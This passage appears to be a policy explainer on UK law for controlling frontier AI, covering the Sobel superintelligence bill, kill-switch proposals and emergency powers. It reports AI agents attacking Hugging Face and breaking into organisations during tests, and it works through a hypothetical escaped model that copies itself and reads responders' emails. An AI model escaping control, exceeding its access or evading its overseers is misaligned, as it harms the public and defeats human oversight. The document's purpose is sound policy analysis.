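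The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or set conditions on takeovers and on some transfers of technology. Buyers must notify the government before they take more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including some kinds of AI. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Ministers could use the Act to review a foreign buyer's purchase of a London laboratory, but not the laboratory's decision to train a model with its own money, because that involves no deal.

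The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, is still not law. UK Parliament papers show that peers were working through amendments in Grand Committee, the Lords' detailed scrutiny stage, in early September 2026. 10 Downing Street was still promising to pass the bill on 30 November, with a new amendment on whether the rules should cover government services. The bill would regulate data centres and outside IT providers for the first time and require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As introduced, it would also let ministers give directions to regulated firms when an attack threatens national security.

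Even the bill's reporting rules could miss an AI failure. According to an outside submission on the bill, published by UK Parliament, firms would report how long an incident lasted, how many users it affected and how far it spread, but not whether AI was involved. A regulator could record a new kind of AI failure as an ordinary outage and miss the pattern if it recurred. The submission proposes flagging incidents that involve machine learning and sending those reports to AISI.

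An older law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, might reach further than any of these. It requires employers to protect the public, as far as is reasonably practicable, from risks that their work creates, and inspectors can prohibit an activity that risks serious injury. Its wording could cover an AI laboratory, but the inspectors have few if any frontier AI specialists, and they would have to show that a model that did not yet exist was dangerous.

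Victims can also sue. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found several ways a business could be liable for harm from AI under existing private law, sometimes without being at fault. The prospect of paying damages may make a company more careful about ordinary accidents. It works poorly for catastrophes, because nobody could sue after human extinction and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

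| Law | Could it stop a dangerous training run? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulation | No | Only for a regulated use, such as medicine |
| Data protection | Only if the developer misuses personal data | Only on the same ground |
| Online safety | No | It can restrict an online service because of its content |
| Investment screening | Only through conditions on a deal | Only through conditions on a deal |
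| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not in normal circumstances | Not in normal circumstances |
| Health and safety | Possibly, but this is untested | Possibly, but this is untested |
| Private law | No, though it may deter one | No, though it may deter one |

### The promised bill

Labour promised in 2024 to fill this gap with binding rules. That November, Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that he would legislate within a year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

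People often use "statutory footing" for two different changes to AISI. One would give it a legal right to test models, and so power over companies. The other would make it a separate legal body, which would protect it from ministers, as the Climate Change Act protects the Climate Change Committee, but would not necessarily give it power over anyone.

Ministers had intended to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported, citing Labour sources, that they had delayed it until at least the summer to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The Commons and the Lords had fought a long dispute over copyright in that year's data bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The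 change added a much harder argument, between AI companies and artists, to a fairly narrow measure on testing.

A witness told a parliamentary committee that ministers were also rumoured to have delayed the consultation into the new year. The government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness objected that it would do little about systems such as ChatGPT. That narrow focus on future models was the bill's main attraction for people worried about AGI.

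In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd answered a written question for the technology department about what powers it was considering over a superintelligent AI that threatened national security. She said the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously" and that AI was already regulated, according to Parallel Parliament. By 16 July 2026, four days before Burnham took office, a minister had told the Lords that the government was bringing forward a regulation for growth bill to help Britain seize the opportunities of AI, according to proceedings reproduced by Westminster Brief. The bill provides for sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which regulators relax some of their rules.

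By then, ministers or their colleagues had attributed the delay to Washington, to copyright and to existing regulators being adequate. Because the explanation kept changing, removing any one obstacle would probably not have produced a bill.

Burnham's government has gone a little further in its statements. In September it refused to support a ban on superintelligence, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

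The principles Burnham announced on 30 November would make a reasonable outline for a bill. He told Byrne that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts should check how they manage risk, perhaps from inside the laboratories. But 10 Downing Street only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. Under a voluntary system, a company can let inspectors in and still control what is published. In the same exchange, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

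### The Sobel bill, clause by clause

The most detailed proposal before Parliament is Alex Sobel's bill, which comes from outside the government. ControlAI wrote it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. A draft from May, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the definition in Sobel's bill, which is almost identical to the one in the draft, though other clauses may have changed.

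Clause 3 defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence or computing power, so it would not go out of date if engineers learned to train models more efficiently. It also does not require the system to act on its own, so a prosecutor might apply it to a powerful hacking tool that helped a gang to evade the police and attack the power grid.

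Nobody can check whether a model meets this definition before it exists, so clauses 4 to 6 cover three kinds of "precursor", which the Home Secretary would specify in more detail through regulations.

| Precursor | What the draft includes from the start | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from chips designed for AI | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what |
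| Skills | Attacking computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | A ban |

The main offence, in clause 7, is intentionally trying to develop a superintelligence or helping to develop one, or recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so. Good intentions and compliance with a voluntary safety code are not defences. Clause 9 bans anyone, including the government, from deploying or operating a superintelligence, so the Ministry of Defence could not build one either.

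Clauses 7 and 8 bring the ban much closer to present-day AI. Under clause 7, deliberately making a model much better at one of the four skills counts as helping to develop a superintelligence. A security company that trained a model to break into networks autonomously could face the main charge, even if it only wanted to test its clients' defences. Under clause 8, a court would presume a substantial risk whenever a developer's work had materially improved one of these skills. AISI's figures show cyber skills improving so fast that almost every new frontier model would probably trigger the presumption. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had ignored the risk or gone ahead when a reasonable expert would have stopped.

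Clauses 12 to 14 contain the controls on precursors. Suppliers of computing power would have to report customers they suspect of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Developers would have to filter dangerous material out of their training data and avoid rewarding a model for dangerous skills. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution is supposed to work, and review that explanation at least every six months.

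Clause 14's ban on automated research is the part most relevant to Burnham's "tipping point". It covers AI that does a substantial share of AI research and sets its own methods or aims, unless a person has approved them before each important stage. Anthropic already lets Claude lead some of its research under human supervision. Whether that would be legal in London depends on whether the supervisors approve each stage beforehand or review the work afterwards.

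Most of the rest concerns enforcement. Individuals who commit the main offence could go to prison for life. Companies could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, the same maximum as under the Online Safety Act. A company with sales of £10 billion a year could be fined up to £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also order the model to be destroyed.

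Employees who contributed to an offence would also be guilty, unless they could show that they did not intend to, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. But the draft also protects whistleblowers and provides more lenient treatment for people who report their own accidents.

Inspectors could enter business premises, test any AI system there and forbid the company from watching the test. That last power would help with a problem AISI already has, because a company that sees the questions can train its next model to pass. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity likely to break the law and contribute to a superintelligence. Clause 29 adds an emergency power that does not require a breach. Under clause 31, another public body could enforce the law, and AISI is an obvious candidate. Sobel had already suggested in LabourList the previous December that AISI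 could help police a ban.

Part 5 would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban by treaty, hold ministerial meetings on it twice a year, and prepare in case somebody builds a superintelligence anyway. Clause 38 limits the offences to work carried out in Britain or substantially directed from there. An American company could therefore build the same system in California without breaking the law, even if British customers used it, as long as the work was done abroad and not substantially directed from Britain.

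The draft also contains some slips. For example, clause 20 sets the penalty for an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9). MPs and parliamentary lawyers normally correct such errors in a bill's later stages, if it gets that far.

Sobel's bill probably will not become law. The Commons scheduled its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for Friday 13 November. On such Fridays, MPs usually debate only the first few bills on the list, and a single MP can block any of the others that day by objecting. There is no known record of a debate or vote on Sobel's bill. It was unlikely to pass anyway without the government's support. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back it, but the government called it the wrong approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

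### What two committees want instead

On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. Mondaq quotes the committee's concern about the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights by artificial intelligence systems". The committee's inquiry had covered much more than extinction. At a hearing that February, members including Sobel questioned the regulators for online safety, data protection and equality, according to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

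Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires governments to take reasonable steps to protect people from known dangers to life, and this duty could apply to AI. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had breached it after methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities two years before the explosion. A court would be much more cautious about a disputed forecast than about a known physical hazard like the methane, but ministers could not claim they had received no warning about AI, because AISI's letter gave them one.

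A single regulator would be responsible for the model itself, but it might spend most of its time on complaints about facial recognition and automated job applications, because those arrive every day and a loss of control may never happen. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single regulator for a different reason in a Lords debate on 4 June, reported by Parallel Parliament. He wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. Another speaker in the debate wanted to put the principles into law, and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Both proposals would leave existing regulators in charge, and most of them deal with a model only once somebody is using it.

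Byrne's committee looked more closely at development. Companies told the committee they would not release an unsafe model, but it heard that each applies its own threshold and decides for itself whether its models cross it. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under the bill, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. It could require independent checks, pause high-risk training, block a release and suspend a service already in use.

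Keeping AISI separate is sensible, because companies would have less reason to stop cooperating with it if another body issued the penalties. The separation would be incomplete, because companies would know that the regulator acts on AISI's findings.

### A London laboratory prepares a training run

Suppose a London laboratory will start training a much more capable model in six weeks. Its engineers expect the model to do most of their research with little supervision. They will direct the work from London, using rented chips in Texas.

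Under present law, ministers might not find out that a laboratory was planning the training run. If AISI heard of the plan, it could ask for details and offer to test the model, and the laboratory would probably agree, as most have. If the laboratory refused, ministers could call its chief executive, criticise it in public or threaten to legislate. The data regulator could ask about personal information in the training data. An inspector willing to test whether the 1974 Act applies could try to prohibit the run, but the laboratory's lawyers would challenge the order.

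The powers of a statutory AISI would depend on the statute. The narrow bill that ministers considered in 2024 would have required the laboratory to hand over its model for testing. That would be too late if the danger arose during training, or while the laboratory was using the model for its own research. A stronger version could require the laboratory to describe a training run beforehand and report the model's capabilities at several points during it. AISI would then know far more, but it could only tell ministers, who would have no power to stop the run.

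Licensing would shift the burden of proof to the laboratory, which would have to explain in writing why a training run was safe and how it would keep control of the model. It could not start until the regulator was satisfied. Britain already regulates nuclear reactors this way, and nobody may build or operate one without a site licence. Deciding which laboratories need a licence would be difficult. If the rule applied only above a certain amount of computing power, a laboratory might train a model just below that threshold and improve it afterwards.

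The laboratory's plan to let the model do most of the research would very probably break the Sobel bill's ban on automated research, so the laboratory would need advice from a criminal lawyer before starting. The Texan chip supplier would have no duty to report the run to the UK government, but the engineers could still be guilty because they would be directing it from Britain. The Home Secretary could send in inspectors and suspend the work. If the whole team moved to California before starting, the law would no longer apply.

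| | Present law | Statutory AISI | Licensing | Sobel bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | Voluntary | Only if Parliament requires it | Required | Not required, but British chip suppliers keep records |
| Testing the model | With consent | By right | As a condition of the licence | By right, without the company watching |
| Stopping the run | No practical power | No | By refusing or suspending the licence | By suspension notice |
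| Blocking release | No practical power | Only with an extra power | Yes | Yes, if it would break the ban |
| Who has to make the case | Nobody | AISI gathers evidence | The laboratory shows the run is safe | Prosecutors prove a crime, with help from a presumption |

### The case for and against binding rules

Critics of a ban can reasonably say that nobody should face life imprisonment under a definition that experts cannot apply. Two competent scientists could disagree about whether a given model could "render ineffective" the police. ControlAI answers that the precursors can be measured and that ministers would define them in regulations. This would work better for chips, which officials can count, than for a skill such as manipulating people. A licensing law would also need clear terms, but a company in doubt could ask the regulator before starting work, instead of learning at trial whether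 the work was legal.

Ministers also worry that developers would leave. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and American companies have opened offices there to hire British researchers. The closest evidence comes from the European Union, where the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models since August 2025 to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice on how to comply. Meta refused to sign but did not withdraw from Europe. This suggests that companies will accept testing and reporting duties to keep a large market. It is much weaker evidence that they would stay under the Sobel bill, which would ban some of their researchers' work and which they could escape by moving those researchers.

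Even a perfectly enforced British law would cover only a small part of the world's AI development, because companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, as Byrne's committee acknowledges. In September the government rejected a legal "kill switch", arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This argument is stronger for extinction than for most harms. A British ban on a dangerous drug protects British patients whatever other countries do, but a British AI law would not protect Britain from a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California.

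Supporters of regulation reply that Britain can set conditions for companies that want to sell here. For example, Britain could require any company that wanted to sell to British hospitals and banks to let AISI test its models first, wherever it had trained them. This is a serious argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, and the White House has reportedly already delayed AISI's access to new American models. A company forced to choose between the two governments would probably obey the American one, and British users would lose the model. Second, conditions on sales don't cover a model that the company never sells, and recursive self-improvement would happen inside a laboratory, on a system that the company might keep for itself.

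DeepMind is the exception, because British law already applies to its London staff. If developers had to notify the government before a large training run and report how much of their research AI was doing, ministers would learn things about at least one leading developer that they cannot now demand to know. Having such a rule would also make it easier for Britain to ask other countries to adopt one.

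Byrne's committee also makes an economic argument for a safety law. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and says that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. The estimate does not show that adoption depends on trust, and a safety law would add only the gains from any extra adoption it caused.

The strongest argument for acting now is that laws take a long time to pass. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has no powerful opponents, yet it has been in Parliament for nearly thirteen months. At the pace AISI has measured, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete grows about sixfold in that time. If ministers waited for proof of danger before drafting a bill, developers would release several generations of models before it became law. If recursive self-improvement came with as little warning as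 AISI fears, ministers might not have time to pass a bill at all.

Waiting to legislate also has benefits. A law written in 2023 would probably have focused on the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since improved models by letting them use more computing power when they answer, which such a law might not have covered. Rules written in a hurry can also protect large companies, which can afford the lawyers, from smaller competitors.

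Duties to notify, report incidents and allow testing cost little and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. A power to stop a training run could cost a company billions if officials used it wrongly, so Parliament has more reason to set strict conditions on it. Parliament could pass the power now and require a vote before ministers first used it, which would avoid most of the delay of passing a new bill later. Ministers might still leave the power unused, as they have with powers in the Crime and Policing Act.

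## What would happen in an AI emergency

Parliament has not passed any of these bills. If an AI system got out of control next month, ministers would have to respond with the arrangements they use for floods, terrorist attacks and cyber-attacks. These work best when somebody raises the alarm early and everyone knows who is in charge, neither of which is certain with AI.

### From the first alarm to recovery

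The police, councils and health services handle most emergencies without help from ministers. Central government gets involved when a crisis is too large or unusual for these services, and then follows roughly the same steps each time.

The first step is detection, which different bodies handle for different risks. The Environment Agency monitors river levels, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, takes reports of cyber-attacks. The National Situation Centre, which the Cabinet Office opened in 2021, gathers data on emerging crises for ministers. Officials then call the lead department for that kind of risk, and the Cabinet Office picks one if the choice is unclear. It might have to do so in the middle of an AI crisis, because the National Security Risk Assessment has no entry for an AI emergency and the technology department no longer exists.

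In a serious emergency, the Cabinet Office calls a meeting of COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Which ministers, officials, police officers and intelligence staff attend depends on the crisis, and the Prime Minister or the lead department's secretary of state usually chairs. They start from one agreed summary of the facts, so that departments don't argue from different information. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so a minister given a task there still needs legal authority to carry it out.

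Ministers can also call on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The government's chief scientific adviser normally chairs it and chooses members to suit the emergency, such as epidemiologists during Covid-19. In an AI emergency, many of the best-qualified people would come from AISI or the AI companies, perhaps including the company whose model had escaped.

Departments, emergency services and companies then carry out the decisions. Recovery can last much longer than the emergency, and a different department may lead it.

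### How Britain found out in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day, according to the dates in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages over several days without anyone noticing, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

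Nothing published shows that OpenAI warned the British government before its public announcement. If ministers learned of the attack from the announcement, they learned ten days after it began. Burnham had become Prime Minister the day before the announcement and was breaking up the department that would have received a warning. The government responded slowly. In September, Narayan announced the programme for incidents involving AI agents, and proposals on reporting followed in October.

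Other developers then checked their own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* says a configuration mistake had left the test systems connected to the internet, although testers had told the models they were in a simulation. Mondaq says Meta reported similar incidents. Researchers have also blamed a swarm of OpenAI agents for more than 2,000 malicious packages that appeared in May on RubyGems, a library of shared software. Britain again depended on companies and outside researchers to discover and disclose the incidents, some of which were more than three months old by then. A government body might not have spotted them quickly either, since AISI took up to three days to notice its own agents' unsanctioned actions.

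The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reacted much faster to the November attack. It detected the incident on the night of Thursday 26 November, took services offline as a precaution and confirmed on Saturday that somebody had tried to break in, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). By Friday, Downing Street had said it had no evidence of attacks on other departments. Pensions and benefits went out as normal. The department put extra staff on its phone lines, as Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* reported, and promised not to penalise claimants who missed appointments because of the attack.

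On Monday Burnham told MPs that the government had been "prepared for this scenario", according to LBC. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that forensic work has not confirmed the suspected use of AI, and that the government has not named the attackers or their tools. The suspicion is plausible because, in other recent attacks, the NCSC has seen more criminals since September use software that lets an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and adapt. By the NCSC's account, these attackers exploited old weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary criminals couldn't, but they worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

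Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause, an expert review of the lessons for other departments and a rapid check of cyber defences across government. When 10 Downing Street listed these measures, it did not mention a COBR meeting. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not have required the department to report the attack, because the bill does not cover government services.

The department could act within hours because it could see its own computers and disconnect them without anyone's permission. The British government could not see the machines that OpenAI's agents were using, or disconnect them without permission.

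### The Civil Contingencies Act

If ministers needed to give orders to somebody else, their broadest power would be Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament votes on them. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, a senior minister such as the Prime Minister or a secretary of state can make them alone. Narayan could not, because he is not a secretary of state.

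The Act sets three tests:

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. This means an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or a war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security.
- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce some effect of the emergency.
- The need is urgent, and existing laws would be too slow or might not work well enough.

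Damage to human welfare means death, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI system that disabled hospital computers would easily meet the first test, even if it was running abroad, because the emergency can start outside the UK. A system that had escaped but done no harm would be a harder case, because a threat to national security is enough by itself only if it comes from war or terrorism. Ministers would have to argue that the system endangered lives or essential services, and they would probably rely on AISI for the evidence.

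Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers could use them to seize or destroy property, restrict travel, deploy the armed forces or suspend other laws, so they could also order a data centre to disconnect a customer or shut down. The regulations must be proportionate. They cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes, change the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

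Ministers must put emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days after they are put before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and the Houses can also amend or cancel them. Even approved regulations last no more than 30 days, although ministers can then make new ones. Keeping regulations in force throughout a year-long threat would require 13 consecutive sets.

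No government has used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, ministers relied on a public health law from 1984 and took the Coronavirus Act through Parliament in six days. Parliament can legislate that fast when nearly everyone agrees there is an emergency. AI has no equivalent of the 1984 law, so ministers would have more reason to use Part 2, but nobody has experience of writing emergency regulations under it under pressure or defending them in court.

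### The argument over a kill switch

In June 2026 Alex Sobel proposed a narrower power, with support from ControlAI and 11 other MPs, including Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let a secretary of state order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped cause a breach of important computer networks and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would then have had seven days to report to Parliament.

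The amendment would have required data centres to prepare by installing any equipment they needed to obey an order, keeping a secure line to the government and holding regular exercises. After a shutdown they would have had to report on what went wrong and fix it before reopening. If officials closed a site themselves, its operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation.

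The amendment probably left out a case that matters for loss of control, an unreleased model running in secret. It covered AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Miotti wrote that the power would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, as reported in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the amendment's definition makes this doubtful. The AI Kill Switch Act now before the US Congress has a similar gap. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model.

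The British government did not endorse Sobel's proposal. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled his own amendment in the Lords, arguing that the security services and regulators had "no specific agile statutory mechanism" to compel a shutdown. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that companies were clearly responsible for developing their products safely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is much more worried about AI than the government is, agreed that a national switch would do little. He said in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

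These arguments count against a switch meant to protect Britain from a model running in California, but they are weaker if the model is running in a British data centre, where an order would stop the machines there and any attacks coming from them. The government's reply dealt mainly with blocking access to models rather than cutting the power to computers.

An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot made a more practical objection in TechRadar. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. The executive would prefer companies to track what each agent can access, so that they can remove one agent's access without shutting down the rest. That would be better for most incidents, provided the company has kept good records and the agent has stayed within the company's systems.

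An attacker could also gain control of a switch, and a remote way to shut down every British data centre would be an obvious target for a hostile state. In the Commons debate that covered Sobel's amendment, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. The secure line and the exercises carry much less of that risk, and ministers could require them without the switch.

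Ministers may still end up with powers similar to the kill switch the government rejected. The cyber bill's national security directions would apply to larger data centres, though nobody has tested whether a direction could close one. In February, Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament could scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted. The minister said yes, but Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). A week before the government rejected the kill switch, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

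An older power, in section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, also lets a secretary of state direct Ofcom to suspend or restrict a telecoms provider to protect public safety or national security. Ministers might use this to cut a data centre's connections, but everyone else who relies on that provider could lose service too.

### An unreleased model on rented computers

Suppose that on a Friday evening in California, security staff at an AI company discover an unreleased model running without permission on computers rented from several cloud companies. Some of the computers are near London, where it is 2 a.m. on Saturday. The model has not yet damaged anything.

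| Period | Who would know | Who would decide | Under what power | Step with no owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The developer and perhaps the cloud companies | The companies | Their contracts | Telling the British government |
| First day | AISI, the NCSC and the Cabinet Office, if somebody calls | Officials, then whoever chairs COBR | Mostly requests to companies, perhaps a police warrant | Leading the response |
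| First week | Ministers, allied governments and probably the public | The Prime Minister | Emergency regulations in Britain and diplomacy abroad | Confirming that no copies remain |

In the first hour, the cloud companies could act fastest, because their contracts normally let them suspend an account. They might disagree with the developer about whether to shut the machines down at once or watch the model long enough to find other copies. That choice could affect Britain for weeks, but no British official would have a right to take part in the decision. The developer would have no general legal duty to tell Britain about the escape. Its staff might call a contact at AISI or report the incident to the NCSC, or they might spend the night talking to lawyers and US officials.

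If a call came on Saturday, the NCSC could work with the cloud companies to trace the British machines. AISI might already know the model, since IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October that the institute again had access to major American models before release. The Cabinet Office would need to choose a lead department. The culture department now sponsors the cyber bill, the Home Office deals with computer crime, and the Cabinet Office contains AISI and the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office would be the sensible choice, but no public document says it would take charge.

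A British data centre would probably agree to switch off machines running an escaped AI model. If it refused, perhaps because it doubted the evidence or feared claims from other customers, the police could ask a court for a warrant to seize the machines. The police would normally have to show reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had committed a crime. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes people who intend to gain unauthorised access, so there might be no offence under the Act if nobody meant the model to escape.

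By Monday Burnham would probably be chairing COBR. If a data centre operator still refused to cooperate, he could use the Civil Contingencies Act to make emergency regulations, provided he was satisfied that the model threatened serious damage, even though it had not yet done anything. If ministers made the regulations on Monday and laid them before Parliament on Tuesday, both Houses would have to approve them by early the following week. The regulations would not apply to computers in Ireland, Singapore or Texas, so diplomats would have to ask other governments to act.

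Somebody would eventually have to declare the emergency over. The developer could say it had found every copy, but it would have an interest in saying so. AISI could check the developer's method, but it has no power to inspect the records. Without a trustworthy answer, ministers would not know whether to renew the regulations or let the data centre reopen.

### What planners wanted, and what ministers adopted

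Two papers from 2025 anticipated several of these gaps. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Preparing for AI security incidents* argued that the British government lacked the legal powers to handle an AI disaster and should obtain them in advance. It proposed that ministers be able to make companies share information about a dangerous model and to restrict access to it in an emergency. Companies might accept such powers more readily than permanent regulation, since the powers would mostly affect them only when something had gone wrong.

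RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* divided the response into detection, escalation and containment. It recommended that governments and developers agree what counts as a loss of control, which warning signs to look for and when a company has to alert the government, and that they prepare containment measures in advance. Mengesha and colleagues regard plans like RAND's as too narrow because each covers a single type of threat.

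| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make AI developers report incidents | Not in force, though an amendment to the cyber bill may allow it |
| Restrict access to a model in an emergency | Ministers explored this in September but rejected a kill switch |
| Agree on warning signs | AISI tests for some, but no published result sets off a response |
| Give developers a fixed route to the government | Contacts are voluntary and informal |
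| Prepare and rehearse containment | The government is funding work on AI agent incidents but has published no plan |

Incident reporting has come closest to adoption. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) called for the systematic collection of AI incidents three years before the Hugging Face attack. In the *Clause 15* debate, published on TheyWorkForYou, a minister explained that the cyber bill would require data centres to tell Ofcom and the NCSC about some near misses as well as actual disruption. An amendment in the Commons would have given the national cyber incident team 72 hours to pass technical details to AISI whenever machine learning was materially involved. The American bill would allow 15 days for a report to the Department of Homeland Security.

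On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that consultation and secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, will follow. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute found little definite commitment in the plans and warned that reporting duties might fall only on the victims, such as energy companies, and not on AI developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, had the opposite worry, because she read the new clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect any AI company in the world whose products supplied an essential service, and to make it test its models. They could both be right, since ministers may take a wide power and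 then use little of it.

Even the broad version of the reporting rule might miss an escaped model that had never been supplied to anyone. The Hugging Face agents, the Anthropic models and AISI's own agents all caused trouble during tests, so a rule that applies only from commercial use would take effect too late for the kind of incident that happened in 2026.

### Would a cyber response stop a loss of control?

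Ordinary security methods would probably be enough for small incidents. AISI used them to contain its agents within about an hour of discovering them. Good passwords and prompt software updates also leave an escaped system, like a criminal, fewer computers to break into. If every loss of control were like those in 2026, the government would mainly need faster warning and a clear leader.

A more capable system would be harder to deal with. The DWP could disconnect its computers, protect the payment system and restore services at its own pace, because the attackers were outside and the department knew which machines belonged to it. With an escaped model, responders would have to find every copy, because a single missed copy that could spread again might restart the emergency. If there were 20 copies and investigators had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, which would be an excellent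 success rate against ordinary malware, they would find all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Criminals also have reasons to stop, such as a ransom payment or the fear of arrest, that may not influence an AI system. If the system could read the responders' emails, it might learn their plans. COBR has secure communications, but the hospitals, cloud companies and councils that carry out its decisions mostly use the same networks as everyone else, as do the government's emergency alerts to mobile phones. RAND's advice to prepare containment beforehand is most useful here, because responders would have little chance to design separate communications after the system had escaped.

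The DWP attack fits the tentative ratings by Mengesha and colleagues, who rated governments as better able to improvise against a cyber-attack than against a loss of control of AI. The department coped because it had technicians, backup arrangements and an agency to call, all of which predated concerns about AI.

If people lost control of AI systems gradually, there would be no obvious moment to call COBR, and ministers would struggle to show on any particular day that the need was urgent enough for emergency regulations. If the government eventually wanted to switch the systems off, hospitals and banks might no longer have enough staff who knew how to work without them.

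## What Britain can achieve abroad

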